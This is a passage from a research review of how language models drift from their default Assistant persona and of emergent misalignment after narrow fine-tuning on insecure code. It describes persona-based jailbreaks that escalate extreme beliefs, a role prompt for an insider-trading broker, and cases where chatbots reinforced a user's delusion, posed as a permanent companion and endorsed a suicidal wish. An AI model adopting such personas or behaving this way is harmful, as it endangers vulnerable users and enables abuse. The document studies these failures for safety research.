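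The researchers took controversial statements from a debate website and news reports. For each statement, GPT-4.1 chose the most relevant value and wrote two personas with opposite attitudes to that value. GPT-4o mini then responded to the statement three times, once without a persona and once as each persona. It also scored the responses for harmfulness, defined as violating a UNESCO list of global citizenship principles, such as respect for diversity and human rights.

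If none of the responses was harmful, GPT-4.1 revised the statement or the personas and tried again. Its instructions included making the personas' beliefs more extreme and inflexible. It stopped when a response was harmful, progress stalled or it reached the attempt limit. The rates below therefore measure how often repeated attempts starting from each value eventually produced a harmful response.

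| Value assigned to the first persona | Harmful samples | All samples | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 55 | 76 | 72% |
| Tradition | 415 | 695 | 60% |
| Conformity | 82 | 151 | 54% |
| Security | 309 | 617 | 50% |
| Benevolence | 27 | 61 | 44% |
| Hedonism | 14 | 33 | 42% |
| Achievement | 72 | 172 | 42% |
| Self-direction | 165 | 408 | 40% |
| Universalism | 305 | 807 | 38% |
| Stimulation | 25 | 75 | 33% |

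The gap between power and stimulation is too large to be chance, even though each has only about 75 samples and a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The harm labels seem reasonable. Three people who checked 60 responses agreed with the language model on 93% of those it had called harmful.

It is less clear that the values themselves caused the gap. A sample counted as harmful if any of its three responses was harmful, so some of the 55 cases under power may have come from the persona that rejected power. The statements also differed between values, and those about power may have been more inflammatory. The definition of harm isn't neutral between values either, because a character who wants to dominate others is bound to conflict with UNESCO's principles more often than one who wants excitement. Shen and colleagues make this last point in slightly different terms.

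Even with these reservations, the results suggest that some departures from the Assistant are riskier than others. What a character cares about appears to affect how easily an attacker can turn it toward harm, which agrees with the comparison of *angel* and *demon*. But Shen and colleagues measured no activations, so we don't know whether personas built around power lie farther from the Assistant than those built around stimulation, or at the same distance. If they lie farther, the axis would capture some of the difference in risk.

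Someone could check this fairly easily, because Shen and colleagues also gave their harmful personas to open models. Qwen 3 14B's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 without a persona and 0.62 with one. Many of these characters argue about politics in ordinary prose, without the demon's theatrical style. Projecting their answers onto the Assistant Axis would show whether a model has to move as far from the Assistant to become a harmful partisan as it does to become a demon.

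## Drift in simulated conversations, including mystical drift

A model can drift from its default Assistant persona without a role prompt or direct intervention on its activations. Lu and colleagues found that conversations about a user's distress, or about whether the model is conscious, lowered its score on the Assistant Axis, while conversations about code hardly did. But they measured drift only along this axis, so a model that promises a lonely user lifelong companionship and one that talks like a mystic could have the same score despite being quite different characters.

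### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues used a language model to play the user. For each of four domains (coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI), they invented five users, each with a short backstory and a typical way of using chatbots. Another model suggested 20 topics per user, which gave 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns each. The model under study had no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with three models playing the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the result wouldn't depend on the quirks of one. A person read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

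In coding and writing conversations, the score fell slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, it ended up much lower. This happened in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, whichever model played the user.

Each point on the published curves is the average activation across all conversations that reached that turn, projected onto the axis. The curves omit turns reached by fewer than ten conversations. A gently falling curve could mean that every conversation drifts slightly or that a few fall sharply while the rest stay put. An alarm with a fixed threshold would catch the sharp falls but might miss the slight drift. The later points also include only the longer conversations, so if the most troubled users talked longest, the average could fall even if no single conversation had moved.

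Lu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users probably don't behave exactly like people, and they suggest repeating the study with human participants.

### What the latest message explains

To find out what moves the score, the researchers turned about 15,000 user messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and tried to predict the score of the model's next reply from the message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the score, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

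Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message and much less on the model's previous position. This is consistent with the latest message explaining only 10% of the change in position, because the change also depends on the message before it. If consecutive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain about half as much of the change as of the position, or roughly 27% to 39%. In practice, a user who is distressed in one message is usually still distressed in the next, so the model's score stays low and most of the remaining change is noise. For example, if the message explains 65% of the variance in position and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the latest message would explain only 12% of the change, even if the model's previous position had no effect.

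The two figures therefore fit a model that simply follows its user, though they don't rule out some accumulation over the conversation. Predicting each score from both the latest message and the previous score would test this more directly. Part of the 53% to 77% may also come from differences between domains, since embeddings easily separate a question about test coverage from a confession, and these come from domains with different average scores.

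The users in the therapy and philosophy conversations may have caused much of the model's movement. The word "drift" is slightly misleading because it suggests that a model moves farther away simply by talking longer.

The researchers also grouped similar messages and looked at the groups with the highest and lowest scores. Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions kept the model near the Assistant. Scores were lowest after four kinds of message:

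- demands that the model reflect on its own nature
- requests to describe what its experience feels like
- disclosures of emotional vulnerability
- requests to write in a particular voice

Like the gothic story mentioned earlier, requests of the last kind would cause false alarms. One user just wanted a passage made rougher and more ironic, with a hint of spiritualism.

### Case studies and capped replays

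In one of several conversations that Lu and colleagues describe, the opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps people with insider trading. The score started low and fell further when the user asked about the broker's background. It rose when the user asked how a hobby investor might do research, and after enough of these questions it returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had answered the earlier unethical requests every time, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of its attempts.

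The attempts that Qwen did not refuse bear on the dispute between the two readings, because the replies just before them had scored as normal. If the score fell again while Qwen was answering, the case fits the departure-first reading, in which a model leaves the Assistant persona before it turns harmful. If the score stayed normal, the case would be a small example of a separate route to harmful behavior. Comparing the scores of the refusals with those of the other answers would help distinguish the two.

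The other cases involve vulnerable users and no jailbreak:

- A user came to believe that Qwen was awakening, and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality.
- A traumatised user withdrew from other people. Qwen presented itself as a permanent companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide.
- A distressed user grew attached to Llama. Llama claimed a special relationship and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

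The score was low, or had been falling for some time, when these replies appeared.

The researchers then replayed each conversation, keeping the user messages the same but applying activation capping, which stops the score from falling below a set level. The capped Qwen discussed consciousness more cautiously and encouraged the isolated user to seek out other people. The capped Llama treated the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim that these were the best possible answers.

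A replay can't show how the conversation would have gone with capping, because the user was replying to the uncapped model. A more cautious reply might have led the user to write something different next. The replays are also not a fully independent test of capping, because the researchers used the case studies to validate the settings they had chosen using jailbreaks.

Raising one score improved the answers in three different situations, so a low score probably contributed to the harm in each. But Qwen and Llama may not have become the same character in all three, just as a drug can lower fever in patients with different infections.

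### Movement off the axis

The trajectories Lu and colleagues discuss run along the Assistant Axis, with a comparison along the closely related PC1. They show how far the model had moved from the Assistant in that direction, but not whether the delusional, intimate and mystical conversations differed from one another along other directions.

The labels on the role map's components allow only guesses about how these conversations drifted along them. Qwen's third component has *caregiver*, *counselor* and *healer* at one end, so the conversation with the isolated user might have moved that way. The second component in both Qwen and Llama runs from *swarm*, *hive* and *egregore* (a group mind in occult writing) to *teenager*, *amateur* and *procrastinator*, and the two models order the roles along it similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Talk of an awakening machine mind could plausibly move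 toward the *swarm* and *hive* end.

They would be easy to check, because Lu and colleagues released the full transcripts of the case studies and anyone with enough computing power can run Qwen and Llama. A researcher could feed each transcript through the model that wrote it, record the activations at every reply, and project them onto the first ten or twenty components.

The scores for this purpose would have to come from individual conversations rather than the 100-conversation averages. The default Assistant sits near the middle of the later components, so movements in opposite directions could cancel out in an average. If half the therapy conversations moved three units toward the caregivers and the other half moved three units toward the hackers, the average would not change.

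*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond when users grow too close to them, separates some of the behaviours that a single score merges. A language model plays a user who increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, becomes attached to it or comes to depend on it, and two other models judge the replies. Each of eight chatbots was tested with four kinds of user under five conditions, including a control, with five trials of each, for a total of 800 conversations. *CoMPASS* links treating the chatbot as a person to Lu and colleagues' finding about demands for self-reflection, and links attachment and dependence to their finding about emotional disclosure.

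*CoMPASS* scores text, not activations. Running its conditions on an open model while recording activations would show whether attachment and dependency move the activations to the same region, and whether treating the model as a person moves them to a different one.

### Is the mystical voice the far end of the axis?

All of Lu and colleagues' models spoke mystically when pushed very far from the Assistant, so mysticism might simply be what lies at that end of the axis. Some of the geometry supports this. In Qwen, the trait vectors that point most strongly away from the Assistant include *enigmatic* and *dramatic*, and those that point toward it include *transparent* and *grounded*. A prophet is more enigmatic than a consultant, so a model's score should drop somewhat whenever it talks like a prophet.

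But *subversive* also points away from the Assistant, and so do roles such as *pirate* and *comedian*, which have little to do with mysticism. *Esoteric* helps define the third trait component in Gemma and Qwen, not the first. So a low score on the assistant axis seems to be part of the mystical voice in these models, but something else must distinguish that voice from others that score low.

Steering that strong may also distort what a model writes, so a mystical voice that appears in unsteered conversation would be better evidence of where the character lies. The best-known example comes from a model whose activations outsiders cannot read.

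### Claude's spiritual bliss

In 2025, Anthropic reported a pattern in conversations between two copies of its Claude model. Kyle Fish, who studies AI welfare at Anthropic and is one of Lu's co-authors, described it in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. When the copies were free to talk about anything, they soon began to discuss their own consciousness, became more and more euphoric, and ended in something like meditation. Fish and his colleagues called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

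Claude also entered the same state in automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of those interactions, according to an account by Anthropic quoted by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the pattern to a slight trait of Claude's ordinary character. On this account, training Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious made it "kind of a hippie", and two hippies talking alone will eventually discuss consciousness. In *Claude Finds God*, Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish, likewise compares the conversations to a feedback loop.

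In a simple model of such a loop, each message has a spiritual tone from 0 to 1, and each reply has 0.9 times the tone of the message before it, plus 0.1. If a person keeps sending messages with a tone of 0, each reply scores only 0.1, which few people would notice. If two copies of the language model reply to each other, starting from a tone of 0, the tone reaches 0.65 after ten messages and 0.96 after thirty. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that a reply depends mostly on the latest message, since in a conversation between two copies the language model writes that message too.

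*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post that sets out rival explanations, also considers whether the pattern is a sign of malfunction. Identical copies of a model might confuse their identities and describe the confusion as a loss of self. A model with a crowded memory might fall back on spiritual language because it requires less context. Or a model that cannot determine whether it is conscious might avoid the question by adopting philosophies that deny the distinction between self and world.

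*Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) gives evidence against the explanation that the copies confuse themselves with each other. Anthropic had repeated its two-copy test on new versions of Claude, and the behaviour had seemed to disappear. Korpman found it in 5% of two-copy conversations with Claude Opus 4.5, but in 98% of conversations where a single copy talked to itself. A single copy has no other copy to confuse itself with, so the confusion can't be necessary. The feedback explanation is still possible, because a model talking to itself also reads its own words and continues from them. But it would need a further assumption to explain why feedback rarely produces the behaviour between two copies of Opus 4.5.

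Later versions also changed in the monologue setting, where Korpman reports 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8. But other kinds of monologue, including one with a menu of topics, could often bring the behaviour back. Training may have weakened the tendency itself, or mainly its expression in the settings that are easiest to test. These percentages also depend on what counts as spiritual, so the contrast between settings is more informative than any single figure.

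Whether the bliss state is a departure from the Assistant depends on what causes it. If Claude's ordinary character is mildly spiritual, the conversations might begin close to the default Assistant and move little along an axis built for Claude, at least at first. If the model falls into a separate character, the score on that axis should drop early. Nobody seems to have published activations from these conversations, so the mystical voice of steered Qwen and the bliss of Claude may have little in common beyond vocabulary.

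The two cases may also differ in their effects on people. Two copies of Claude exchanging gratitude harm nobody directly, but Qwen's praise for a user's theory of machine consciousness worked against the warnings of the user's family.

### Long coding sessions

Coding kept Lu and colleagues' models near the Assistant, but their conversations were short compared with sessions in which programmers let a model work on a project for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding-agent sessions donated by volunteers. Their main comparison of 23 models used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

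The researchers copied the session at 12 points and asked each copy a question, so that the questions could not influence the session itself. A short message first told the model to set the coding task aside. The questions covered topics such as its identity, its experiences and its favourite programming language. For example, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python and praise it after hours of coding. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). To calculate the "drift gap", the researchers subtracted this score from the score for the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, which controls for the effect of length alone.

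The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. Among models tested at all 12 measurement points, the average gap ranged from −0.15, slightly more assistant-like than after filler, to 0.83. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted the gap well. The gap often appeared by the first measurement and then persisted, rather than growing as the session went on. Excerpts from unrelated sessions and shuffled text from the same session had a similar effect, so the particular history doesn't seem to matter much.

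This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' result for coding, because they measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the subject to the model itself. A model could remain entirely Assistant-like while fixing a bug and still answer a personal question differently afterwards. Ding and colleagues define drift as an observable change in how the model answers, and they don't claim that any persona inside the model has changed. Choosing Python is also a mild departure, and a user might well prefer it to another disclaimer.

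To check the judge, the researchers used a program to measure six features of 600 answers, including hedging phrases, expressive phrases, dashes and length. The first principal component of these features accounted for 35% of the variance, and answers that scored high on it tended to be ones the judge labeled as drifted. If the six features had varied equally and independently, each component would have accounted for about 17%. One direction therefore stands out in the text, as it does in the role map, but 65% of the variance lies along other directions, and some of that surely reflects punctuation rather than character.

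Other judges ranked the answers similarly (correlation 0.75) but agreed only moderately on the exact scores (kappa 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The main results use five questions about the model as a programmer. With all 25 questions, the gaps were smaller for 22 of the 23 models.

Keeping the session in context had both good and bad practical effects. When models continued the same task, they used tools more accurately, which Ding and colleagues attribute to what the models remembered about the task. In ordinary chat, they wrote at greater length and broke simple format instructions, such as to give one command and nothing else. A developer couldn't tell from a drift score alone which of these effects to expect.

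One short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and gave an example of the desired format reversed the drift, restoring the assistant manner in nearly all the models measured. Results from placebo exchanges suggest that the content of the reminder was not essential and that interruptions generally restore the manner. Something similar may have happened when a few ordinary questions brought Qwen back from its insider trader persona to the Assistant.

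### Measures that move in different directions

A chatbot's behaviour can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audited AI companions in conversations with vulnerable users over four weeks. During that time, the companions pushed back on users more often but asked fewer probing questions. In a second annotation by a different model, the share of replies that pushed back rose from 2.9% to 6.0%.

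Users brought a stable mix of situations to the companions, so a change in the users probably doesn't explain this, though they may have disclosed more within each situation. More pushback is arguably closer to the behaviour Lu and colleagues wanted from a capped model. Fewer questions could mean the companion is paying less attention to what is wrong. A single measure of drift might rise, fall or stay level, depending on how it weights these two changes.

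An agent can retain its persona and still stop speaking as that persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied long-running agents whose persona was set by a system prompt. None of 20 sessions failed while the prompt was present on every turn. Without the prompt, the agent also kept its identity in all 20 sessions that resumed after a conversation rich in the persona. But when a single automated check-in replaced that conversation, all ten sessions failed in some way, and in eight of them the agent visibly separated itself from its persona. Repeating the exchange up to 15 times did not make failure more likely, so here too the type of exchange mattered more than the number.

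An agent that has drifted could later behave like its persona again without speaking as that persona in the first person. Judging by its manner, a reader would think it had recovered, but asking it who it was would suggest otherwise. The Assistant Axis probably mixes manner with self-identification, because the role-playing answers used to construct it differed from the Assistant's in both.

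## What fine-tuned models show

Fine-tuning can change a model's character without a role prompt or a long conversation, because it changes the weights. Researchers can run the same text through a model before and after training and compare the activations to see how far they moved and in which directions. In the experiments so far, most of this movement also occurred after harmless training, and only a small part was specific to models that misbehaved.

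### Emergent misalignment and its first explanations

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws or expressed harmful intent, but the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers were misogynistic, and some were about destroying humanity. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 5% for an open Qwen model specialised in coding.

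A change of character would explain why the misbehaviour is so broad. Someone who quietly sabotages software is probably unpleasant in other ways, so a model that learns to write sabotaged code may take on the rest of that character.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they linked several features to the misbehaviour, including a "toxic persona" feature that also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Strengthening this feature made misalignment worse, and weakening it suppressed misalignment. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used trait vectors instead and found that fine-tuning tended to shift models along several of them together.

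Neither result establishes how many directions are involved. If two trait vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, moving a model 2 units along the first raises its score on the first by 2 and on the second by 1. Both scores change even though the model has moved in only one direction. The scores would be the same if the model had also moved a long way in a third direction, perpendicular to both vectors.

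### Two directions in Qwen2.5

Drake and Eberstadt tested two explanations of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning might undo some of the post-training that made the model an assistant, moving it back toward its base version, or it might strengthen one particular misaligned character. Both could produce similar answers, but the two explanations predict different movements in activation space.

The researchers fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 32B on the insecure code, and on a control set that answers the same requests with secure code. They used two training methods. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it was and learns a correction to it:

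W′ = W + BA

Here B has only r columns and A only r rows, so the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can write to. The researchers usually set r to 32, in a model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. Adapters need far fewer computing resources to train, so they are more likely to be used for large models.

For each fine-tuned model, the researchers averaged the activations over a fixed set of texts and subtracted the average for the model they had started from. They compared this shift with two directions in the later layers:

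alignment axis = mean activation of the chat model − mean activation of the base model

persona direction = mean activation on misaligned answers − mean activation on aligned answers

The two directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of magnitude 0.04 to 0.06. The table below gives the cosine between each model's shift and each direction, from one training run.

| Starting model | Method | Code | Cosine with alignment axis | Cosine with persona direction |
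|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Adapter | Insecure | −0.75 | +0.11 |
| Chat | Adapter | Secure | −0.78 | 0.00 |
| Chat | Full | Insecure | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Chat | Full | Secure | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.05 |
| Base | Adapter | Insecure | +0.24 | +0.15 |
| Base | Adapter | Secure | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| Base | Full | Insecure | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Base | Full | Secure | −0.19 | 0.00 |

All four models that started from the chat version moved a long way back toward the base version, whichever kind of code they had learned to write. The models that started from the base version moved less, some in one direction and some in the other.

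Only the two models with insecure-code adapters moved clearly toward the persona direction, and only they became noticeably misaligned. On eight open-ended questions, 3.4% of answers from the version built on the chat model were coherent and misaligned, compared with 1.8% from the version built on the base model. The rate was below 0.5% for every other model.

In the misaligned chat-based model, the alignment axis accounts for 56% of the squared length of the shift, and the persona direction for about 1%. In the matching secure-code model, the alignment axis accounts for 60% and the persona direction for almost nothing. The persona direction therefore distinguishes the two models despite its small share of the shift, while the alignment axis, the largest component, does not.

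The test somewhat favours this result because Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona direction from misaligned answers by the same kind of adapter-trained model, though the contrast between insecure and secure adapters persisted across five training runs. The direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers took it from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training, 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for random directions of the same length. Both rates are low, so small errors by the judge model could affect the comparison.

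Full fine-tuning moved the chat model against the persona direction on both insecure and secure code. Over four runs, the cosine averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, so this reversal seems to come from the training method rather than the harmful data.

The adapter's rank also made a difference:

| What the training could change | Cosine with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
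|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| Adapter of rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| Adapter of rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| All weights | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The most restricted training did the most damage to the model's character. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this is because a low-rank adapter has too little room to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it fits the examples more easily by strengthening a character who would write such code anyway. In support, they found that pushing the original chat model away from the persona direction made it worse at predicting the insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the same push made almost no difference, presumably because the model had built a separate mechanism. However, the original model's predictions of secure code were about 70% as sensitive to the direction, so the effect isn't specific to insecure code.

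These results may not hold for other models. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, adapters of every rank produced little misalignment. Gemma 2 27B learned to write more insecure code, but only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% without that training, and the difference could be due to chance. But GPT-4o did become broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on insecure code.

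### Whether the alignment axis is the Assistant Axis

The alignment axis could be read as another version of the Assistant Axis, since post-training makes the Assistant the default character. On that reading, the first table would seem to show that a model can move far from the Assistant without becoming harmful, and that harm lies in a perpendicular direction.

But the Assistant Axis is defined by comparing the default Assistant's behaviour with that of other characters within one chat model, while the alignment axis is defined by comparing two models on the same text. The alignment axis therefore includes anything that post-training changed.

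If post-training added the same vector to every activation, whichever character was speaking, the alignment axis would point along that vector. The Assistant Axis would not contain it, because subtracting the other characters' average from the Assistant's average cancels whatever they share. If post-training instead changed only the default Assistant's activations, the alignment axis would be one component of the Assistant Axis, and the two would probably be similar.

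Lu and colleagues found that PC1 pointed in nearly the same direction in the base and chat versions of Gemma, which suggests that post-training leaves much of the arrangement of characters unchanged. Drake and Eberstadt used plain text without the special markers of a chat, so their texts may not have fully brought out the default Assistant. They don't compare their two directions with the Assistant Axis, but someone could do so by computing the axis in Qwen2.5 32B and taking its cosine with each direction.

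Whether the alignment axis is the Assistant Axis would affect the dispute between the departure-first and separate-route readings. The base model with the insecure-code adapter became misaligned while moving toward the chat model, with a cosine of +0.24. If the two axes are the same, harm appeared as the model became more like the Assistant, which only the separate-route reading allows. Otherwise, the result doesn't favour either reading.

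The persona direction could be almost perpendicular to the alignment axis and still overlap substantially with the Assistant Axis, just as the misalignment directions in Nadaf's experiments overlapped an assistant direction.

### More than one misaligned character

The persona direction for insecure code also differs from the direction for general misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on three sets of openly harmful advice. Unlike insecure code, all three made the models broadly misaligned, at rates of 21.7% for medical advice, 13.9% for financial advice and 6.4% for extreme sports. The sports advice scored highest for open harmfulness but caused the least misalignment.

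The researchers computed a persona direction for each kind of training data and compared the directions after whitening. The insecure-code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Random differences between runs can't explain these low values, because directions from repeated runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another.

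The participation ratio of the four directions would be 1 if they were all the same and 4 if they were all perpendicular. The reported cosines give 3.8, so by this measure there are almost as many directions of misalignment as kinds of harmful data.

Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The choice of metric could therefore explain some of the disagreement mentioned earlier over whether misalignment directions from different domains are nearly perpendicular.

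Interventions also suggest the directions are distinct. Removing the medical model's own persona direction from its activations in one band of layers cut its misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction did nothing, and removing the insecure-code direction did not stop the misbehaviour. Removing the medical direction from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but also made the model less coherent.

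Removing the medical model's own persona direction from those layers therefore left nearly half of its misalignment. The researchers also removed the insecure-code direction throughout training, to stop the model from relying on it, and some misalignment again remained. The adapter-trained model was misaligned in 2.0% of its coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead.

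Pushing a model away from a persona direction during training can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the 7B model away from the medical persona direction while fully fine-tuning it on the bad medical advice, the misaligned rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. Pushes in random directions left the rate between 15.5% and 19.4%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push by building the character more strongly. By the same logic, Chen and colleagues had pushed a model toward an unwanted trait, adding the trait's vector during training so that the model had less reason to acquire the trait itself.

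### When every role moves at once

In August 2026, a small team posted preliminary experiments that used the Assistant Axis directly. They compared maps of prompted roles before and after narrow fine-tuning, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Most of the fine-tuned models were emergently misaligned. Of the two controls, one had stayed aligned and coherent, and the other was not misaligned but had become incoherent because of a mismatched prompt format.

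The team wanted to separate two ways in which fine-tuning could make a model misbehave. If the context affects behaviour only by determining which role the model takes, the chance of a harmful answer is a sum over roles:

P(harm | context) = Σ P(role | context) × P(harm | role)

Persona corruption raises the second factor, so the model behaves worse in every role. Role miscasting raises the first factor for bad roles, so the model plays them in contexts where it used to play the Assistant.

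We can't distinguish miscasting from corruption by the rate of harmful answers. Suppose a model answers as the Assistant 98% of the time and as a villain 2% of the time, and that 1% of the Assistant's answers and 60% of the villain's are harmful. The overall rate is 2.2%. If miscasting raises the villain's share of answers to 10%, the overall rate rises to 6.9%. Corruption would produce the same rate if it left the shares unchanged but raised the Assistant's harm rate to 5.6% and the villain's to 70%.

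The team hoped to find a difference in the geometry. For each role, they subtracted the original model's vector from the fine-tuned model's. All the roles moved in broadly the same direction, and none had a negative cosine with the average shift. Two components accounted for between 79% and 100% of the squared length of the shifts.

They read this shared shift as a sign of corruption, since it affects every role. But the aligned control also had a shared shift, so it may be a general effect of narrow fine-tuning. If corruption were the main cause, one would also expect the average misalignment of individual roles to track the model's misalignment in its default state, but it did not. This evidence against corruption is weak too, because the role prompts themselves affect behaviour.

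Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen family but not in Llama. In Llama, the shared shift did not line up with the difference between aligned and misaligned answers.

For its other main result, the team measured how far each role had moved along the original Assistant Axis and subtracted the typical movement. In every family, the more misaligned a model was, the farther its assistant role had moved from the Assistant end relative to the other roles. The default persona, with no role prompt, behaved almost identically (correlation 0.96).

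The team describes this as the Assistant detaching from the other roles, though it may end up closer to them. Suppose the Assistant starts at 4 on the axis and the average role at 1. If fine-tuning moves the Assistant to 2 and the average role to 0, the Assistant has moved one unit farther than the average role, but the gap between them has shrunk from 3 to 2. The Assistant's larger shift fits role miscasting, in which the default persona becomes more like some other character. It also fits the departure-first reading, but it doesn't show whether the shift came before the harmful behaviour or caused it.

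The samples are small, with three to five fine-tuned models per family and between 48 and 200 roles. With only three models, misalignment and the assistant's slide would rank in the predicted order one time in six by chance. Agreement across families makes a chance result less likely, but only the Qwen family had enough models to test for significance. When the team tested many geometric measures at five depths, none of the correlations with misalignment remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

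After removing the shared shift, the team analysed the movement that remained. Its leading component accounted for 17% to 54% of its squared length, compared with 1% to 3% for matched random data. So besides shifting together, the roles move relative to one another along at least one other organised direction. The team suspects that any sign of miscasting would appear there. A useful next step would be to check whether this direction lies along the Assistant Axis or separates harmful from harmless roles in some other way.

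### How fine-tuning turns the axis

Fine-tuning can also change the direction of the Assistant Axis itself. The axis is the default Assistant's average minus the average of the roles, so

new axis = old axis + (shift of the default Assistant − average shift of the roles)

A shift shared by every persona cancels out, so the axis changes only by the default Assistant's movement relative to the other personas. If the old axis is (3, 0) and this relative movement is (−1, 0), the new axis is (2, 0), which is shorter but points in the same direction. If the relative movement is (−1, 1), the new axis is (2, 1), about 27 degrees away from the old one.

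The August experiments measured this angle. The aligned control had the smallest rotation in its family, but the incoherent control's axis rotated as much as the misaligned models' axes did. Rotation may therefore indicate that fine-tuning has damaged a model in some way, but not whether the model is now malicious.

The shared shift does not change the axis, but it can change every score on it, including a well-behaved Assistant's. A threshold set before fine-tuning may therefore be wrong even if the axis still points in the right direction.

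### Characters that become less stable

On both the corruption and miscasting accounts, a misaligned model still plays recognisable characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also damage the model's ability to play any character. The paper calls this persona-model collapse.

They tested the idea with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored items about values such as care, fairness and loyalty. Models answered each item from 0 to 5 while playing 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and repeated each answer ten times. The researchers computed two measures from the ratings:

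- Susceptibility is how much the personas' average ratings differ from one another. It is the standard deviation across personas, averaged over the items.
- Robustness is how stable a persona's ratings are. It is 1 divided by the average standard deviation across repetitions of the same item by the same persona.

The current version of the paper covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5. An earlier version reported the changes below for the first three, relative to each model before fine-tuning.

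| Model | Susceptibility, insecure code | Susceptibility, secure code | Robustness, insecure code | Robustness, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +112% | −9% | −69% | −43% |
| GPT-4.1 | +37% | −20% | −66% | −54% |
| Qwen3-235B | +61% | +2% | −88% | −77% |

The rise in susceptibility is specific to insecure code, but secure code also reduced robustness, by 62% to 88% as much as insecure code did. Training on any code seems to make these models less steady in character, with insecure code having a somewhat larger effect.

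Higher susceptibility means that the personas' answers differ more than before, but it could still reflect a collapse. Costa and Vicente also found that the misaligned models chose extreme ratings more often. If two personas used to average 2 and 3 on an item and now average 0 and 5, the difference between them is five times as large, but the model is expressing their views more crudely.

The earlier version also included DeepSeek-V3.1, whose results show a weakness of the susceptibility measure. After training on insecure code, 75% of the model's ratings were 5, and its susceptibility rose only 11%. When almost every persona gives the same rating, susceptibility can't rise much, however badly the model is doing. The researchers later excluded this model because both fine-tuned versions had answered most open-ended questions with code.

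They also tested whether the misaligned models were simply playing a villain. Three of the original models played eight toxic characters, including a cult lieutenant and a vengeful prison guard, and none of the characters' scores matched those of the misaligned models. The characters scored low on care and fairness. The misaligned models, answering as themselves, still scored high on both, and their scores on other values rose.

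This is some evidence against a single evil character, but a model that agrees strongly with almost every statement may just have learned to give high ratings. Even a deceitful character would claim to care about fairness. Qwen3.5 also didn't follow the pattern, because its ratings still differed clearly between values after training on insecure code.

### Does the number of dimensions rise or fall?

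If misaligned models lose the ability to tell characters apart, their role vectors might vary along fewer dimensions. Costa and Vicente tested this in Qwen3-235B with 1,000 personas. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and calculated the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimensionality introduced earlier.

In the final layer, the ratio fell from its value in the original model by 10.5% after training on insecure code and by about 3.5% after training on secure code, a difference of about 7 percentage points. In most other layers the difference was small and uneven, and over all 94 layers it averaged −0.52 points. The last few layers could account for that average. For example, if the last ten averaged −5 points, the other 84 would average about zero.

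The August experiments found the opposite. The participation ratio rose in every fine-tuned model, controls included, as did two other measures of dimensionality.

| | Persona-model collapse study | August 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
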